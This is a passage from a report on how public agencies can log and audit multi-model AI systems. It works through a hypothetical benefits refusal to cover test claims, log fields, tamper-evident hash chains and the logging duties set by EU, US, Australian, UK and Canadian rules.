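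An agency can learn much more from output tests if it starts them before anyone complains. Gao and colleagues note that the reference answers can come from the same API at an earlier date, so the agency doesn't need the weights. The benefits office could write 25 invented claims and send them to each drafting model every day, with the instructions and settings it uses for real claims. It would date and save the answers, then compare them with the previous week's.

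If Supplier A pointed "drafter-large" at a new snapshot on 6 March and the test detected the change, the office could date it to within a day and match it to the supplier's release notes. If the tests caught every switch, only three of the six combinations of reader version and drafting snapshot consistent with the bill of materials would remain possible.

The office should send the invented test claims both through the router and directly to each model. If the direct answers stay the same and the routed ones change, someone has probably changed the router or a fallback has taken over. The test claims should look like real ones so that no supplier can treat them differently, and the office should replace some of them regularly.

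Daily testing produces many false alarms unless the threshold is strict. Four endpoints tested every day at a 5% false-alarm rate would give 73 a year. At 0.1% there would be one or two, but the office would miss more small changes. It could use the strict threshold for alarms and keep all the answers, so that an investigator can later compare all of February's answers with all of March's.

Those saved answers would also remain available as dated examples of each model's letters after the supplier had retired the snapshot. An expert could train a classifier on them in November.

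The office would know the correct decision for every invented claim, so it could check the decisions as well as the style. For example, it could run a claim through the whole system with a payslip showing 1,640 for the month and 3,280 for the year. A refusal would reveal the fault without any statistics.

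## What must a log record to reconstruct the route?

The office's saved test answers could show how each model behaved in March, but an investigator would still have to infer which model handled a particular claim. Recording this at the time is much easier. A *log* is a file to which software adds an entry whenever something happens. The contractor's software already kept one, but its entry for the refusal letter contained only the name "drafter-large".

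### From questions to fields

The questions that somebody will ask at an appeal determine what the log needs:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Which model did the software request, and which one answered? | Both names, in separate fields |
| Which weights were behind the name? | The snapshot, or a hash of the weights for the reader model |
| Why did the claim go to that model? | The router's version, cost threshold, scores and choice |
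| Did another model fail first? | Every attempt, with the reason for any fallback |
| What did the model read? | The standing instructions, the fact sheet and any retrieved documents |
| Did it use tools? | Each tool call and its result |
| What were the settings? | Temperature, seed, reasoning effort and service tier |
| Did the checker run? | Its snapshot, what it read and what it found |
| What did the caseworker do? | The draft, the letter as sent, and who signed it and when |
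| Which entries belong together? | One identifier for the whole decision |

The log should also state when something did not happen. Schmalbach points out that "no fallback" is information. If the checker's field is blank, an investigator can't tell whether the checker found no errors or never ran.

Keeping both the draft and the final letter shows whether the caseworker introduced the wrong figure. The office could also record how long the caseworker had the letter open, since eight seconds would suggest that nobody looked at the payslip. But *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) warns that logs shouldn't become an excuse for surveillance of workers, and timing every caseworker comes close to that.

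### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report what they are doing, so that logs from different companies use the same field names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes these fields:

| Field | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model that the software requested | Required if available |
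| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.response.id` | An identifier for the answer | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.request.temperature` | The temperature setting | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The standing instructions | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The text sent to the model | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | The text that came back | Opt-in |

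A program can therefore follow the conventions and still record only the name of the requested model, as the contractor's software did. The provider field is mandatory, but it might not show which company's model answered. Many companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, and the logging software may recognise only the format. On a platform like USAi, which uses that format, a log could list OpenAI as the provider of an answer from Claude.

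OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that, by default, tools record only details such as model names, durations and token counts, and omit prompts because prompts can contain sensitive data. In the benefits case, such a log might show that a model received 900 tokens and produced 300, but not how the fact sheet labelled the figure 3,280.

The longer list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for retrieved documents, tool calls and evaluation scores, and the evaluation fields could store the checker's result. It has no fields for the router's version, the reason for the router's choice or a fallback. The contractor could add its own, but other contractors would probably choose different names. The standard names may also change. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially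 released them by 21 August. Each log should therefore record which version it follows.

### Cloud and gateway logs

Cloud companies can keep logs for their customers. *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes how AWS, Amazon's cloud division, does this for Bedrock. Each entry contains the time, a request identifier, the account that made the request, a model identifier, and the full text of the request and answer. Such a log would have preserved the fact sheet. However, logging is off by default, and it misses requests sent through some of Bedrock's addresses. The model identifier may also refer to an *inference profile*, a saved configuration for calling a model, so an investigator might have to find out which model that profile used in March.

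Google's equivalent is also off by default, according to Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses*. Google Cloud lets customers log only a fraction of their requests to reduce storage costs. If the office logged a random tenth of its claims, an auditor could still estimate how often the system misread payslips, but this claimant's request would have a 90% chance of being missing.

Google also offers audit logs that show who accessed a service. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* warns that if a program uses a standard API key, every request appears under the same service account. If 40 caseworkers use that program, the cloud log can't show which of them made a given request.

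A *gateway* is a program through which an organisation sends its model requests. The contractor's router and fallback could both run in the gateway, so its log could include the routing details that OpenTelemetry lacks. Wang, writing for a company that sells gateways, notes that a gateway can log only the traffic that passes through it. In the benefits system, the log would probably leave out the reader model, which runs on the office's own servers, and the caseworker's edits.

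The most important fact to log is which model handled each request, and some suppliers return it with the answer. Microsoft says the `response.model` field always names that model, even when its router made the choice. InfoQ (2026) concludes that customers can therefore audit the router's decisions afterwards. They can do so only if they save the field, and it doesn't show why the router chose that model. Customers should also test the field on their own setup, since a cloud service may return the customer's label for its deployment instead of the model's name.

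### Route receipts

Schmalbach proposes collecting these details in a *route receipt*, a compact record attached to one answer. To see how much of it suppliers already provide, he compared the documentation of eight platforms as it stood on 29 April 2026:

| Platform | Documented parts | Missing from the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Service tier, web searches, data location settings | What an alias pointed to, and a broad record of fallbacks |
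| Anthropic API | Service tier, web searches, citations | A general record of the exact version and the full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier, the model its router chose | Search steps and the region that handled each request |
| Google Vertex AI / Gemini | Fixed and moving model names, routing settings | The route that served a request |
| Microsoft Foundry | Model lifecycle notices, router modes | A route record for each answer |
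| OpenRouter | Routing preferences, the model used after a fallback | Search steps and a unified receipt |
| vLLM | Server settings and logs, visible to the operator | A portable receipt |
| SGLang | Server settings and performance data, visible to the operator | A portable receipt |

vLLM and SGLang are programs for running open-weight models, so an office that uses them can add whatever logging it wants. None of the eight offered a portable receipt for the full route, meaning one that a customer could save with the answer and pass on. Schmalbach ran no live tests, so the survey doesn't show how often aliases move or fallbacks occur. It may also understate what customers receive. Microsoft's row doesn't mention the field that names the responding model, for example.

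His proposed format has ten required fields. They cover the version of the format, identifiers for the receipt and the request, the time, whether the model name is fixed or an alias, any fallback, any safety intervention, the region, whether the answer was complete, and what the supplier has withheld. If Supplier A had failed on 10 March, part of the receipt for the letter might look like this:

```json
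{
  "requested_model": "drafter-large",
  "resolved_model": "supplier-b-drafter-2026-01-12",
  "model_identifier_type": "moving_alias",
  "fallback": {
    "status": "occurred",
    "from": "drafter-large",
    "to": "supplier-b-drafter-2026-01-12",
    "reason": "provider_error"
  },
  "redactions": [
    {
      "field": "router_scores",
      "reason": "trade_secret",
      "visible_to": ["auditor"]
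    }
  ]
}
```

This would rule out Supplier A's five candidate snapshots. But both model names are optional in Schmalbach's format, and half of the required fields accept "unknown", so a receipt can be valid without identifying any model. The format has no standard fields for the router's version, the checker's result or the caseworker's action. It also has no hash of the answer, so only the request identifier links the receipt to this letter. A supplier can add such details in an extension field. Schmalbach maintains the format himself, and it is a proposal rather than an independent standard.

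### Detecting later changes

The contractor runs the log and might have to pay if its router caused the error, so the other parties need a *tamper-evident log*, which lets them detect changes. The simplest kind is a *hash chain*, in which the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash.

In a toy version, the "hash" is the last three digits of seven times the previous hash plus the number in the entry. The chain starts from 100.

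| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reader lists monthly pay of 3,280 | 7 × 100 + 3,280 = 3,980 | 980 |
| 2. Fallback sends the claim to model 3 | 7 × 980 + 3 = 6,863 | 863 |
| 3. Checker flags 0 errors | 7 × 863 + 0 = 6,041 | 041 |

Suppose somebody changes the first entry to 1,640 to make it look as if the drafting model made the mistake. That entry's hash should now be 340, but the log still records 980. Recalculating the whole chain hides the mismatch, but changes the last hash from 041 to 681. Anyone who kept a copy of the original last hash can see that the log has changed. Real logs use formulas such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

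To detect that someone has deleted entries from the end of a log, an auditor needs the latest hash, or at least the number of entries, from a source outside the log. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can recalculate the hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but deleting the last of three entries leaves two that still match.

An outside timestamp can supply that hash. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording the work of AI agents, uses a trusted timestamp, in which an outside service signs a hash together with the time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes placing hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger with copies on many computers, and warns that people must still trust the operator if the operator controls the log. If the contractor had its latest hash timestamped every midnight, it couldn't secretly rewrite the 10 March entry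 in November, but it could still do so before midnight on 10 March.

Checking a hash chain requires every entry, including those about other claimants. A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the entries, then hashing those hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left:

```
              root
            /      \
        h12          h34
       /   \        /   \
     h1     h2    h3     h4
     |      |     |      |
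  entry 1   2     3      4
```

To show that entry 3 is in the log, the office discloses the entry along with h4 and h12. The auditor computes h3 from the entry, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12 to get the root. If this matches a root the office timestamped in March, the entry was in the log then. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof, so a log with 100,000 entries needs about 17 hashes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design whose proof takes only 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. A similar proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains everything in an older one.

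Amazon's CloudTrail, which records activity in a customer's cloud account, already uses a chain. Every hour it writes a digest file with hashes of the latest logs and the signature of the previous digest, according to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*. AWS provides a command that works backwards through the digests and reports any period it can't verify. The digests cover only CloudTrail's own files, so the office would need separate protection for its log of prompts and answers.

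### A design for a full audit trail

A log of individual requests may not show why the system changed. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that also records changes to the system and who approved them. It has separate layers for capturing, storing and using events.

Suppose somebody reworded the standing instructions on 9 March. In the capture layer, the software records the change, and a manager records their approval, the reason for it and any conditions. The storage layer adds both entries to a tamper-evident log. In November, an auditor uses the third layer to list every event between 1 and 10 March and sees that the wording changed the day before the refusal.

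The researchers built a small version in Python. Its main fields identify models, datasets and deployments, but not individual claims, so the contractor would have to put the claim's identifier in a general "details" field. They acknowledge that systems with several components also need matching formats and a way to connect events.

### An unaltered log can still be wrong

A tamper-evident log preserves whatever the software wrote, including mistakes. With a hash chain and a timestamp, the office could prove that nobody had changed the "drafter-large" entry, but the entry would still be misleading because the software wrote it before the router chose a model. The chain would also show no gap if the software never logged a fallback.

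The contractor can test whether its log is accurate by sending invented claims along a known route. For example, it could block access to Supplier A in a test system and check that the log records the switch to Supplier B. Schmalbach suggests a similar experiment on commercial platforms whose terms allow it.

The office can also compare records from companies that have little reason to cover for each other. If Supplier B charges for 100 requests on 10 March but the contractor's log shows only 60 fallbacks, either the log is incomplete or the bill is wrong. If the supplier may have recorded the wrong snapshot, the office would need the cryptographic evidence described earlier.

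### Joining the records

No single organisation sees the whole route. If everyone had kept good records on 10 March, their combined logs might have contained the following entries, which show one way the day could have gone.

| Record | Possible entry | Office | Contractor | Model company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision identifier | d-4f81 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the contractor sends it |
| Claimant's documents | Application and payslip | Yes | No | No |
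| Reader model | Version 2.1, hash 9f3c…07e1, settings and seed | Yes | No | No |
| Fact sheet | Full text, including the label on 3,280 | Yes | Yes | Supplier B and Supplier C, while they keep requests |
| Router | Version 1.8, scores 0.895 and 0.905, chose large | No | Yes | No |
| Standing instructions | Version 14, changed on 9 March | Yes | Yes | Supplier B, while it keeps requests |
| First attempt | "drafter-large", request a-901, server error | No | Yes | Supplier A |
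| Second attempt | Snapshot of 12 January, request b-377 | No | Yes | Supplier B |
| Tools and retrieved documents | None | No | Yes | Supplier B, for tools it runs itself |
| Supplier's serving conditions | Software version, chip and batch size | No | No | Supplier B |
| Draft letter | Full text | Yes | Yes | Supplier B and Supplier C, while they keep the text |
| Checker model | Snapshot of 3 February, no errors flagged | No | Yes | Supplier C |
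| Caseworker | Made no changes, signed at 11:06 | Yes | No | No |

Only the contractor can connect the office's claim to the suppliers' requests. If its contract ends before the appeal, the office may lose that connection. The office should therefore receive a copy of the contractor's entries when each letter is written, rather than after someone complains.

The contractor could generate a random decision identifier when a claim arrives and attach it to every request. The identifier could go in the field that Bedrock's logs provide for customer-supplied information. A random identifier is better than a name or case number because it reveals nothing about the claimant. The contractor should also save the supplier's own identifier for each attempt, since one decision can involve several requests and the supplier will need that identifier to search its records.

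Matching records by time is unreliable because the companies' clocks may differ and two claims may leave in the same second, even at an office that averages one every 29 seconds (1,000 in an eight-hour day).

Suppliers may not want to share their logs, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest publishing *signed pointers* instead. A pointer gives the location of a log entry and a few harmless details, such as the model's version and hashes of relevant files. An auditor with permission can later look up the full entry. The pointer should include the version because the supplier may have deleted the entry before an auditor looks it up.

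### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

Storing text is cheap. If each decision produced 50 kilobytes of records, 100,000 claims a year would need 5 gigabytes, about the size of a film. The office can save some space by storing each version of the standing instructions once and putting only its hash in each claim's record. Connecting the systems, controlling access and answering requests for records cost more than storage. Ojewale and colleagues expect some systems to produce millions of records, which auditors will need software to search.

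Privacy is a stronger reason to limit logging, because prompts can contain people's income, health and family circumstances. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging hashes and redacted summaries, with links to fuller records under stricter access rules. But a hash can't replace the fact sheet, because an investigator can't read the income figure from it. The fact sheet contains only information from documents that the office already keeps, so deleting it after 90 days does little to protect the claimant's privacy. It would be better to keep it with her file for as long as she can appeal, and leave it out of the logs that technicians use every day.

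Suppliers also have trade secrets to protect, such as how their routers score models. Schmalbach's format excludes routing formulas and lets a supplier show different details to users, developers, administrators and auditors. A supplier that withholds something must say so and explain why, for example because of privacy, because it is a trade secret, or because the supplier never collected the information. Auditors can challenge a claim of secrecy, but they can't obtain information that was never collected.

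A supplier can identify a snapshot without revealing anything about it. It could give each snapshot a meaningless code, such as A-7731, and promise never to reuse the code for different weights. If the supplier applied the codes correctly, the office could find every letter that the same snapshot wrote.

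## What do laws and contracts require public bodies to log?

A full record of the refusal would have been about 50 kilobytes, but the contractor's software kept only the name "drafter-large". Whether that broke a rule depends on the country, the date and the contract. Most rules on AI logs are new, postponed or still in draft, and they tend to require traceability in general terms without mentioning the model snapshot or the request's route. Records must also be kept long enough for appeals. The claimant appealed 245 days after the refusal, so a six-month retention duty wouldn't have helped her.

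### The EU's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its main logging duties to "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for benefits. A system that performs only a narrow preparatory task can be exempt from the high-risk category. The contractor would probably struggle to claim this exemption by arguing that its system only drafts letters, because the draft already contains the refusal.

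Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists required fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result, but the article does not require them to show the model's version.

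An auditor could argue that a log can't reveal a substantial modification unless it distinguishes one snapshot from another. The contractor could reply that a separate list of updates serves the same purpose without repeating the version for every claim. Both readings seem possible, so the auditor can cite Article 12 in favor of recording the snapshot, but the article probably doesn't settle whether the log must include it.

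The Act separately requires the provider to draw up technical documentation, including the versions of relevant software, and keep it for ten years. This would help to list the models that could have written a particular letter, but it would not show which one did.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The contractor would probably be the provider here, and the office is the deployer. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. Supplier A provides a model that somebody else built into a high-risk system, so these duties probably wouldn't cover its internal records of snapshots and serving conditions.

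None of this applied on 10 March 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, unless somebody significantly changed the design first. The office's system could therefore run for four years before Article 12 applied to it.

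A technical standard may eventually supply the missing list of fields. In 2025, ISO and IEC circulated a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging. Standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one the European Commission has officially listed under the Act is presumed to comply. Without such a standard, each provider must decide for itself how much traceability is appropriate.

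### US memoranda and records law

If the benefits office were a US federal agency, several memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would apply. M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, which includes systems used as a main basis for decisions about access to public benefits. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. The deadline fell about three weeks after the refusal. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to record the model behind each decision, although they can hardly monitor a system properly without knowing which version it runs.

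M-25-22, issued the same day, covers purchases and encourages agencies to negotiate terms on data, switching suppliers and advance warning of new AI features. M-26-04, from December 2025, concerns the government's "unbiased AI principles" and asks agencies to obtain documents such as model cards, which describe a model's training, uses and limits. These documents help a buyer choose a model but are much less useful for finding out what happened to one claim.

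The longest retention periods come from M-21-31, a 2021 memorandum that has little to do with AI. It told agencies to keep most security-related logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in cold storage, which costs less but is slower to search. The memorandum was meant to help investigators trace intrusions into government networks. A cloud activity log kept for this purpose might show that the contractor's software called Supplier B at 10:52 on 10 March, but it probably wouldn't contain the fact sheet or the router's scores.

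The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions well enough to protect the legal and financial rights of the people those decisions affect. It covers information that documents the agency's business, whether a person or a model wrote it.

The office should probably have kept the reader model's fact sheet, because no other document could show whether the reader or the drafting model confused 1,640 with 3,280. The National Archives lets agencies destroy "intermediary" records, which they create only on the way to a final record, once they no longer need them. That category excludes records that an agency needs as evidence of how it made a decision. The fact sheet is still a difficult case, because the letter replaced it and an official could easily consider it intermediary. The need for evidence also supports keeping the route, although the Act doesn't mention routes,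 and an official who didn't understand the system would have no reason to think of them.

### Routing records in GSA's draft clause

The most specific rule on routing is a draft clause, 552.239-7001, which GSA proposed for its AI contracts in March 2026. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required systems that use reasoning, retrieval or agents to summarise the steps between input and output. The summary would have had to include "Model routing decisions with accompanying rationale" and the sources of any retrieved material, and be available to government staff in places such as an audit trail.

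For the refused claim, such an entry might have read "sent to the large model, score 0.905 against 0.895 for the small one". This would show which model the router chose but wouldn't identify the snapshot, because the contractor could comply by giving the alias. It's also unclear whether a fallback counts as a routing decision, although software picks the model in both cases.

GSA published a heavily revised version in the Federal Register on 17 June that appears to keep the routing duty. BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, complained in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration's Request for Comment* (2026) that the new draft required summaries of "model-routing rationale". The law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) also lists human oversight and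 traceability among the requirements that GSA kept.

The clause does not bind anyone yet. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the official notice, presents the June text as a draft for comment. Comments closed on 3 August, after which GSA would decide whether to proceed by formal rulemaking, by a "deviation" (a departure from its standard contract rules) or both. Jenner & Block expected GSA to add the clause to existing contracts through a later mass update.

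The March draft covered contracts for AI capabilities. The June draft applies only when a large language model (LLM) processes government data, but it can also cover contracts that have nothing to do with AI, such as one under which a consultant uses a chatbot to prepare a report.

### Four roles in the supply chain

The March draft made the main contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI. The June draft divides those companies into four roles and gives each its own shorter clause, which the main contractor must pass on to them. Lawyers call this a *flowdown*. The definitions below follow Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), and the last column applies them to the benefits system:

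| Role | What it does | Who fills it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Developer | Designs, trains or makes available the model | Suppliers A, B and C, and the developer of the open-weight reader |
| LLM System Operator | Hosts and runs the model | Suppliers A, B and C, and the office itself for the reader |
| LLM System Integrator | Selects and configures models for a particular use | The contractor |
| LLM Service Provider | Delivers the finished application to government users | The contractor |

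The contractor can satisfy its duty of care either by passing the clauses on or by getting a statement from someone with authority at each company that the company has met the requirements. Such a statement would be an attestation in the ordinary legal sense and would not involve cryptography.

The main contractor must also disclose which LLMs it uses "or made available" for the contract. It has 120 days from the start of work to do so, unless the contract sets a date. If the contractor had started on 5 January, it could have sent the list as late as 5 May, eight weeks after the refusal.

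Contractors want to shorten that list. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asks GSA to delete "or made available", so that companies don't have to report every chatbot their staff could open. That concern is reasonable for large firms, but the deletion would also keep a fallback model off the list until it first answered a request. BSA suggests limiting the phrase to models that users can reach through features such as menus and search bars. That definition would also leave out Supplier B's model at the benefits office, because the contractor's software switches to it automatically.

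### Notice when a model changes

Under the June draft, a contractor must give 30 days' written notice before a planned "material change", which includes adding, replacing or materially changing an LLM. If it finds that a change makes the model's answers less accurate or more biased, it must report the change within seven days. Emergency changes require immediate notice, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The law firm PilieroMazza adds that contractors must make reasonable efforts to let the government use a replacement model alongside the old one, for 30 days if the replacement is a major version and 15 days if it is a minor one.

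These notices could provide much of the information a log would. If Supplier A planned to point the alias "drafter-large" at a new snapshot on 6 March, it should have told the office by 4 February. An investigator could use the filed notices to find which snapshot the alias pointed to on 10 March, even if nobody had recorded the snapshot with each letter.

The rule also makes aliases hard to use, which may be its most useful effect. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot, so a contractor relying on one couldn't give 30 days' notice unless the supplier warned it well before the release. The easiest way to comply would be to request a fixed snapshot and change it deliberately. The contractor's own software would then always show which snapshot it had requested.

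ACT, which represents small software companies, objects in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that almost anything could be a material change. The draft's definition covers any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. Modern systems have many components, and people or automatic tools may change each one several times a day. ACT says it isn't feasible to collect and report all these changes. It's probably right, and an office that received 300 notices a week would soon stop reading them.

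BSA proposes a definition that excludes routine updates, performance improvements and ordinary configuration changes. It would also let companies use their public release notes instead of writing to each contracting officer. Release notes would be enough for an investigator if they gave exact dates. But under this definition, a supplier could describe nearly every new snapshot as a performance improvement, and the contractor could call a new cost threshold in the router a configuration change. A workable compromise might be to require notice of every change in snapshot, routing rules or standing instructions, and to exempt most other changes.

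### Audit logs without the government's data

GSA also wants to stop suppliers' staff from reading government data, so the June draft requires audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". That term covers prompts, answers, metadata and even logs, apart from technical details such as token counts and processing times that reveal nothing about the government's use.

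Read literally, this would keep the fact sheet's income figure out of the log. Even the entry "claim d-4f81 went to Supplier B" might count as metadata. GSA almost certainly didn't mean that, since it asks for a record of routing in the same draft. But the overlap still gives a cautious contractor a reason to log too little.

Contractors must also provide tools that let the government keep its own detailed records of processing, which offers a solution to this problem. The contractor could log only identifiers, versions and choices, while the office stored the prompts and answers where the contractor's staff couldn't read them. BSA proposes a similar arrangement, in which only authorised government users can open the logs.

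However, PilieroMazza notes that the contractor has to provide such tools only if they are commercially available and technically feasible. Schmalbach's survey in April found that none of eight platforms documented a portable receipt for the full route. A supplier could cite that gap to argue that a complete record isn't commercially available. The qualification makes sense for a small firm that would otherwise have to build its own logging system, but it makes the government's rights depend on what vendors already sell.

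Logs can also be lost when a contract ends, because the contractor must then delete all government data and certify the deletion, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. The draft's definition of government data includes logs, so the contractor might have to destroy the only record that links a claim to its suppliers' requests. The draft gives the government a right to export its data, with the metadata needed to use it. An office that replaces its contractor should use that right before it accepts the certificate of deletion.

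### What the exemptions leave out

The clause doesn't apply to an LLM that is part of a "common commercial product", such as a word processor or map navigation, or one that is incidental to the main purpose of the purchase. If the caseworker had used a word processor's writing assistant to tidy up the letter, the assistant could have introduced a mistake, and the clause would have required no record of it.

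It is unclear how common a product must be to qualify for the exemption. ACT points out that ChatGPT might qualify because it is widely used, while a specialised model for health or finance might not. The Coalition would extend the exemption to commercial products generally, including those that reach a model through an API. Most of the models in this report are commercial products that customers use through an API, so the requirements might then cover few of them.

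The Coalition also proposes that "processed by a LLM" cover only data that goes directly into the model, not the work of surrounding components. This would affect multi-model systems in particular. The router reads the fact sheet before any drafting model does, but its small prediction model probably isn't an LLM, so the router's work might fall outside the clause under this definition.

A separate exemption lets contractors withhold proprietary source code, model weights and trade secrets, as both Crowell & Moring and Letson and colleagues explain. Neither the name of a snapshot nor the fact that a fallback occurred is a plausible trade secret. Scores might qualify, because a competitor with thousands of them could learn how the router works. The contractor might disclose the router's choice with only a vague reason, such as "selected for expected quality". An auditor would then know which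 model the router picked, but not whether the router had followed its own rules.

### Can an integrator compel disclosure?

The contractors mainly object that the clause requires information they don't have and can't obtain. The Coalition argues that most contractors integrate or use other companies' models and can't compel those companies to disclose the intermediate steps that GSA wants. Large model companies sell on standard terms they don't negotiate, and don't write separate compliance statements for each customer's contract. BSA says the requirements would have to "flow up" to companies that may have no connection with the government contract.

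Open-weight models are the clearest example, because their developers may never learn that a benefits office downloaded one. The Professional Services Council, another contractors' group, called the flowdown of contract requirements to these developers unworkable (PSC, 2026), and ACT would exempt developers who don't host a service. An exemption would hinder an investigator very little here, because the office has the model's weights and can hash them and log the settings without the developer's help.

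The objection is stronger for closed models. Only Supplier A knows which snapshot its alias pointed to at a given minute, what software served it and how large the batch was. If Supplier A refuses to say, the contractor can't find out. It would be unfair to hold the contractor liable for lacking this information, and the Coalition asks for a safe harbour for companies in this position.

But the contractor already has most of the information needed to record how requests are routed. It runs the router, knows when a request failed and wrote the standing instructions. It can also save the model name that each supplier returns. The Coalition itself accepts that integrators can document their own implementation, including their prompts. The argument about leverage is therefore a good reason to soften the duties on training and weights, but a poor one for dropping the routing record.

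The Coalition also objects to logging where staff use a commercial chatbot as a general aid. It reads the draft as requiring each person to log each use, which it calls unworkable, and says a list of the LLMs used on the contract would be enough. That objection is reasonable for consultants' prompts. For decisions about benefits, though, a list has the same weakness as a bill of materials, because it's identical for every claim. The burden on staff is also a weaker argument there, because software can write the log automatically.

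The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those that accept, which would avoid much of the dispute. GSA buys for most of the federal government and has far more leverage than a single contractor. If it required the companies to return an exact snapshot identifier with each answer, every contractor could log it.

The clause might also have less effect on military purchases than on civilian ones. BSA points to a law from the 2026 defence budget that will stop the Pentagon from requiring clauses in commercial subcontracts unless they appear on a list it has yet to publish. Because the Pentagon often buys through GSA's contracts, a model company could owe a record to a civilian agency but not to a military one under the same contract.

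### Australia, the UK and Canada

The Australian government's 2025 technical standard for its agencies' AI systems comes closest to calling for agencies to log the snapshot, because it calls for version data in audit logs. But "version" could still mean the release number of the contractor's application, which wouldn't change when Supplier A updated an alias. An agency that adopts the standard should specify whether it means the version of the contractor's application or of the supplier's model.

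Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly affects decisions or deals directly with the public. The template has fields for the model's name and version. Journalists and claimants can read these records without permission, which is not true of most logs. But each record describes the tool, not individual decisions, and a department might update it only once a year. The claimant would have learned from the record that the office used Supplier A's models, and possibly that it had a fallback, but not what happened on 10 March.

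Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions in federal departments. It requires an impact assessment and documentation of the system's decisions. Departments that use proprietary software must also secure a right to access and test it, including earlier released versions, for purposes such as an audit or a court case. This allows something like a replay, which none of the other rules here provides. Exercising the right is easiest when the department has a copy of the software. A department that uses a closed model through an API would need its supplier to keep or restore the old snapshot, and suppliers rarely promise either in their standard terms.

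### What public auditors can demand and have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has a legal right to see their records. Federal contracts also commonly give it access to a contractor's records for three years after the final payment. Under the usual clause for commercial purchases, the contractor needn't create any record it wouldn't otherwise keep. GSA's draft has a similar limit, since contractors asked by the government to prove compliance would hand over "existing" documentation. An auditor who arrived in November could demand the contractor's log and would receive a line containing "drafter-large".

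European regulators will face much the same limit under Article 21 of the AI Act, which requires a provider to give them access to its automatic logs on a reasoned request, but only to logs under its control.

Auditors have so far looked more at whether agencies know what AI they have. In 2023, GAO checked the AI inventories of 20 US agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate entries in 15 of them. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across the Dutch central government and found only about 5% of them in the public register. In 2025, the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which works with the National Audit Office, reported that departments had published only 33 transparency records as of January that year. An agency that can't list its AI systems is unlikely to know which model snapshot answered a particular request.

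GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is its latest review of defence AI. It examined how the Pentagon applies its policy on responsible AI, which includes ethical principles from 2020. One principle is that AI should be "traceable", which the Pentagon defines in terms of auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A military unit could meet that definition with good design documents and still have no record of which model produced a given result.

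The report found problems with cooperation and staffing. The Pentagon's chief AI office writes the policy, while the military services and defence agencies carry it out. GAO recommended that the chief AI office specify who does what in the forum where these bodies discuss problems, and how often it meets. It also recommended action on the shortage of suitable staff, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI. Because the work is divided, no single office would necessarily hold the logs, and an investigator trying to attribute a decision to a specific model might have to ask each service separately.

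Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 AI use cases, or situations in which it uses AI, as of February 2026. Maven, which GAO gives as an example of the Pentagon's AI work, switched models during the year. A list of use cases could therefore stay the same and still be accurate even if all the models behind it changed.

### The rules against the refused claim

The table shows whether each rule would have required a record of the model, snapshot and route behind the refusal letter if the rule had applied to the office on 10 March.

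| Rule | Model | Snapshot | Route | Unit of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Implied | Arguable | Arguable | Events while the system runs |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Yes | Software versions | General design only | The system |
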